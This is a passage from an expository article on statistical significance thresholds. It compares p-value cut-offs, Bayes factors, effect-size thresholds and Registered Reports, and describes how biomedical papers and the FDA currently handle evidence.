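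Lakens and colleagues note that genetics uses a very low significance level to correct for the number of tests. With a million tests, a level of 5 × 10⁻⁸ keeps the expected number of false positives at 0.05. Lakens and colleagues therefore don't accept genetics as a precedent for lowering the level in a study with one hypothesis. But geneticists have also reasoned from prior odds and power, which the Wellcome Trust consortium used to derive its earlier level.

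The Bayes factors for the consortium's 21 associations ranged from 10⁴ to 10⁷³, according to Berger and Benjamin, and 20 of the 21 have replicated. With the consortium's prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the odds of a real association therefore ranged from 1 to 10 up to 10⁶⁸ to 1. The threshold was based on average odds of 10 to 1, so a reader who learns only that a result passed it can't tell whether the association is probably false or almost certainly real.

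### Bayes factors in place of p-values

Reporting a Bayes factor for each result would preserve this information. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part IV*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, who support the 0.005 proposal, demonstrate the method on a study of American voters. Among the 183 participants, those who had seen an American flag expressed a greater intention to vote for the Republican candidate in 2008 than those who hadn't (p = 0.045).

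| Effect prior | BF10 |
|---|---|
| Default Cauchy, scale 0.707 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy with the most favourable scale | 1.8 |
| One-sided default Cauchy | 2.0 |
| One-sided Cauchy with the most favourable scale | 3.2 |
| Curve centred on an effect of 0.35 | 5.5 |
| Exactly the observed effect | 7.6 |

Wagenmakers and Gronau conclude that the evidence is weak under any prior, and that researchers shouldn't reject a null hypothesis on this basis. The table supports them, but it also shows a problem with simply replacing p-values with Bayes factors. A researcher could choose the prior in either the first or the fifth row in advance, and Wagenmakers and Gronau say the fifth suits small to medium effects in general. One paper could therefore report a Bayes factor of 1.0 and another 5.5 for the same data, and readers would need to know the priors to see why.

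Many papers don't tell them. In 2024, five methodologists published an examination of 167 articles, mostly from psychology, that used Bayes factors to test hypotheses. They looked for ten questionable practices and found at least one in 89% of the articles. Some of the practices were:

| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Describing the evidence without mentioning that it compares two hypotheses | 62% |
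| Concluding outright that an effect exists or doesn't exist | 35% |
| Not mentioning the effect prior | 30% |
| Interpreting the Bayes factor as the odds that a hypothesis is true | 20% |
| Treating a Bayes factor near 1 as evidence of no effect | 4% |

In addition, 35% of the articles justified the prior only by saying that it was the default.

Researchers also make several of these mistakes with p-values. One article stated that a Bayes factor of 10 means H1 is ten times more likely to be true than H0, which is correct only if the two were equally likely beforehand. Another reported a Bayes factor of 0.86 as anecdotal evidence for the null and concluded that there was no difference.

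The 89% figure makes the situation sound worse than it is. The most common practice is partly a matter of wording, since repeating after every number that the evidence is relative to a particular H1 is tedious. Omitting the prior is more serious, because readers then don't know what the researcher tested. The five methodologists suspect that researchers have carried over habits from significance testing, where a paper can report a p-value without describing the alternative hypothesis. They recommend that researchers report the prior, explain it and show how the result changes under other priors. Doing all this gives readers much more than a p-value does, but a single Bayes factor with a label such as "moderate" isn't clearly an improvement on a p-value.

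### Dropping thresholds altogether

In 2019 Blakeley McShane and colleagues proposed abandoning statistical significance instead of redefining it. They would treat the p-value as a continuous measure and give it no priority over considerations such as earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism and the quality of the data. They object to 0.005 as well as 0.05 because any cut-off puts results with nearly the same evidence into different categories. In a study with 50 observations and a prior spread of 0.5, p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 give Bayes factors that differ by only about 3%, but only the first is significant at the 0.05 level.

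Professional statements have been more cautious. A psychology journal banned significance tests in 2015. The following year, the American Statistical Association issued a statement that warned against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but didn't prescribe a replacement. In 2019 the association's journal published 43 papers on what might come next, with an editorial that urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". A task force appointed by the association's president responded in 2021. As Patra and Jha summarise its statement, p-values and significance tests remain valid tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The two official statements are compatible, since the 2016 one criticised misuse and the 2021 one defended proper use, but neither specifies what a researcher should conclude from p = 0.03.

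The best objection to having no thresholds is that people still have to make decisions. Patra and Jha's imaginary school district must decide whether to buy the reading app. Before the study, it decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. This is also a threshold, but it applies to the size of the effect and comes from the decision itself. If the two studies in the running example were about this app, the large one would be enough to show that the district shouldn't buy it. Its result is significant, but its whole confidence interval lies far below 0.2. The small study wouldn't be enough to decide either way.

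Pericchi and Pereira apply a threshold of this kind to the Princeton random-event data, where 50.018% of flips went in the intended direction. The odds are about 2 to 1 that the true success rate is within 0.02 percentage points of 50%, and 169 to 1 that it is within 0.03. A rate this close to 50% is the same as 50% for almost any practical purpose. But someone asking whether the mind can influence a machine at all would care about even the smallest departure, so no single effect-size threshold suits every question either.

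The rules give different verdicts on the running example, although both studies have the same p-value:

| Rule | Small study (n = 50) | Large study (n = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | Significant | Significant |
| p below 0.005 | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| Good's standardised p-value below 0.05 | Reject H0 | Don't reject H0 |
| BF10 above 3 or below 1/3 (prior spread 0.5) | Inconclusive | Evidence for H0 |
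| Confidence interval compared with 0.2 | Inconclusive | Too small to matter |

The two fixed cut-offs are the only rules here that can't distinguish the studies.

### What papers and regulators do now

These proposals have had little visible effect on what biomedical researchers publish. *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015* (2016), the source of the 96% figure given at the start, examined almost 13 million abstracts. Patra and Jha cite an update by Choi and colleagues (2026) that extends the analysis to 2025. Since 1998, between 94% and 98% of papers that report p-values have included at least one at or below 0.05. Reported p-values still cluster at 0.05 and 0.001.

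The share of papers that draw their main conclusion from a p-value below 0.05 may be lower than 96%, because a paper that reports 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of including at least one such p-value even if every null hypothesis is true. For readers who want to calculate Bayes factors, the share of p-values in abstracts that are reported exactly is more worrying. It rose from 18% in 1990 to 51% in 2015, but was still only 50% in 2025.

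A change in how journals select papers seems to make more difference. Journals accept Registered Reports based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of Registered Reports did. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a reader can take a p-value of 0.03 from a Registered Report more or less at face value, because the journal would have published the study whatever the result and the researchers had committed to an analysis in advance.

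The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approved a drug, which in practice usually meant a p-value below 0.05 in each. An ineffective drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025²) of passing both tests in the right direction. Suppose both trials had 80% power for the expected effect and both just reached p = 0.05. Each then has a Bayes factor of 4.8 for that effect over no effect, and the combined Bayes factor is 23. So two borderline results can be reasonably strong evidence, provided that the company didn't run several other trials and leave them out.

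Regulators who accept Bayesian methods have generally also considered error rates. The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices advises companies to work out, often by simulation, how frequently their design would give a positive result for an ineffective device. A company can define success as, say, a 97.5% probability that the device works, but it may have to raise that threshold if the simulations show too many false positives.
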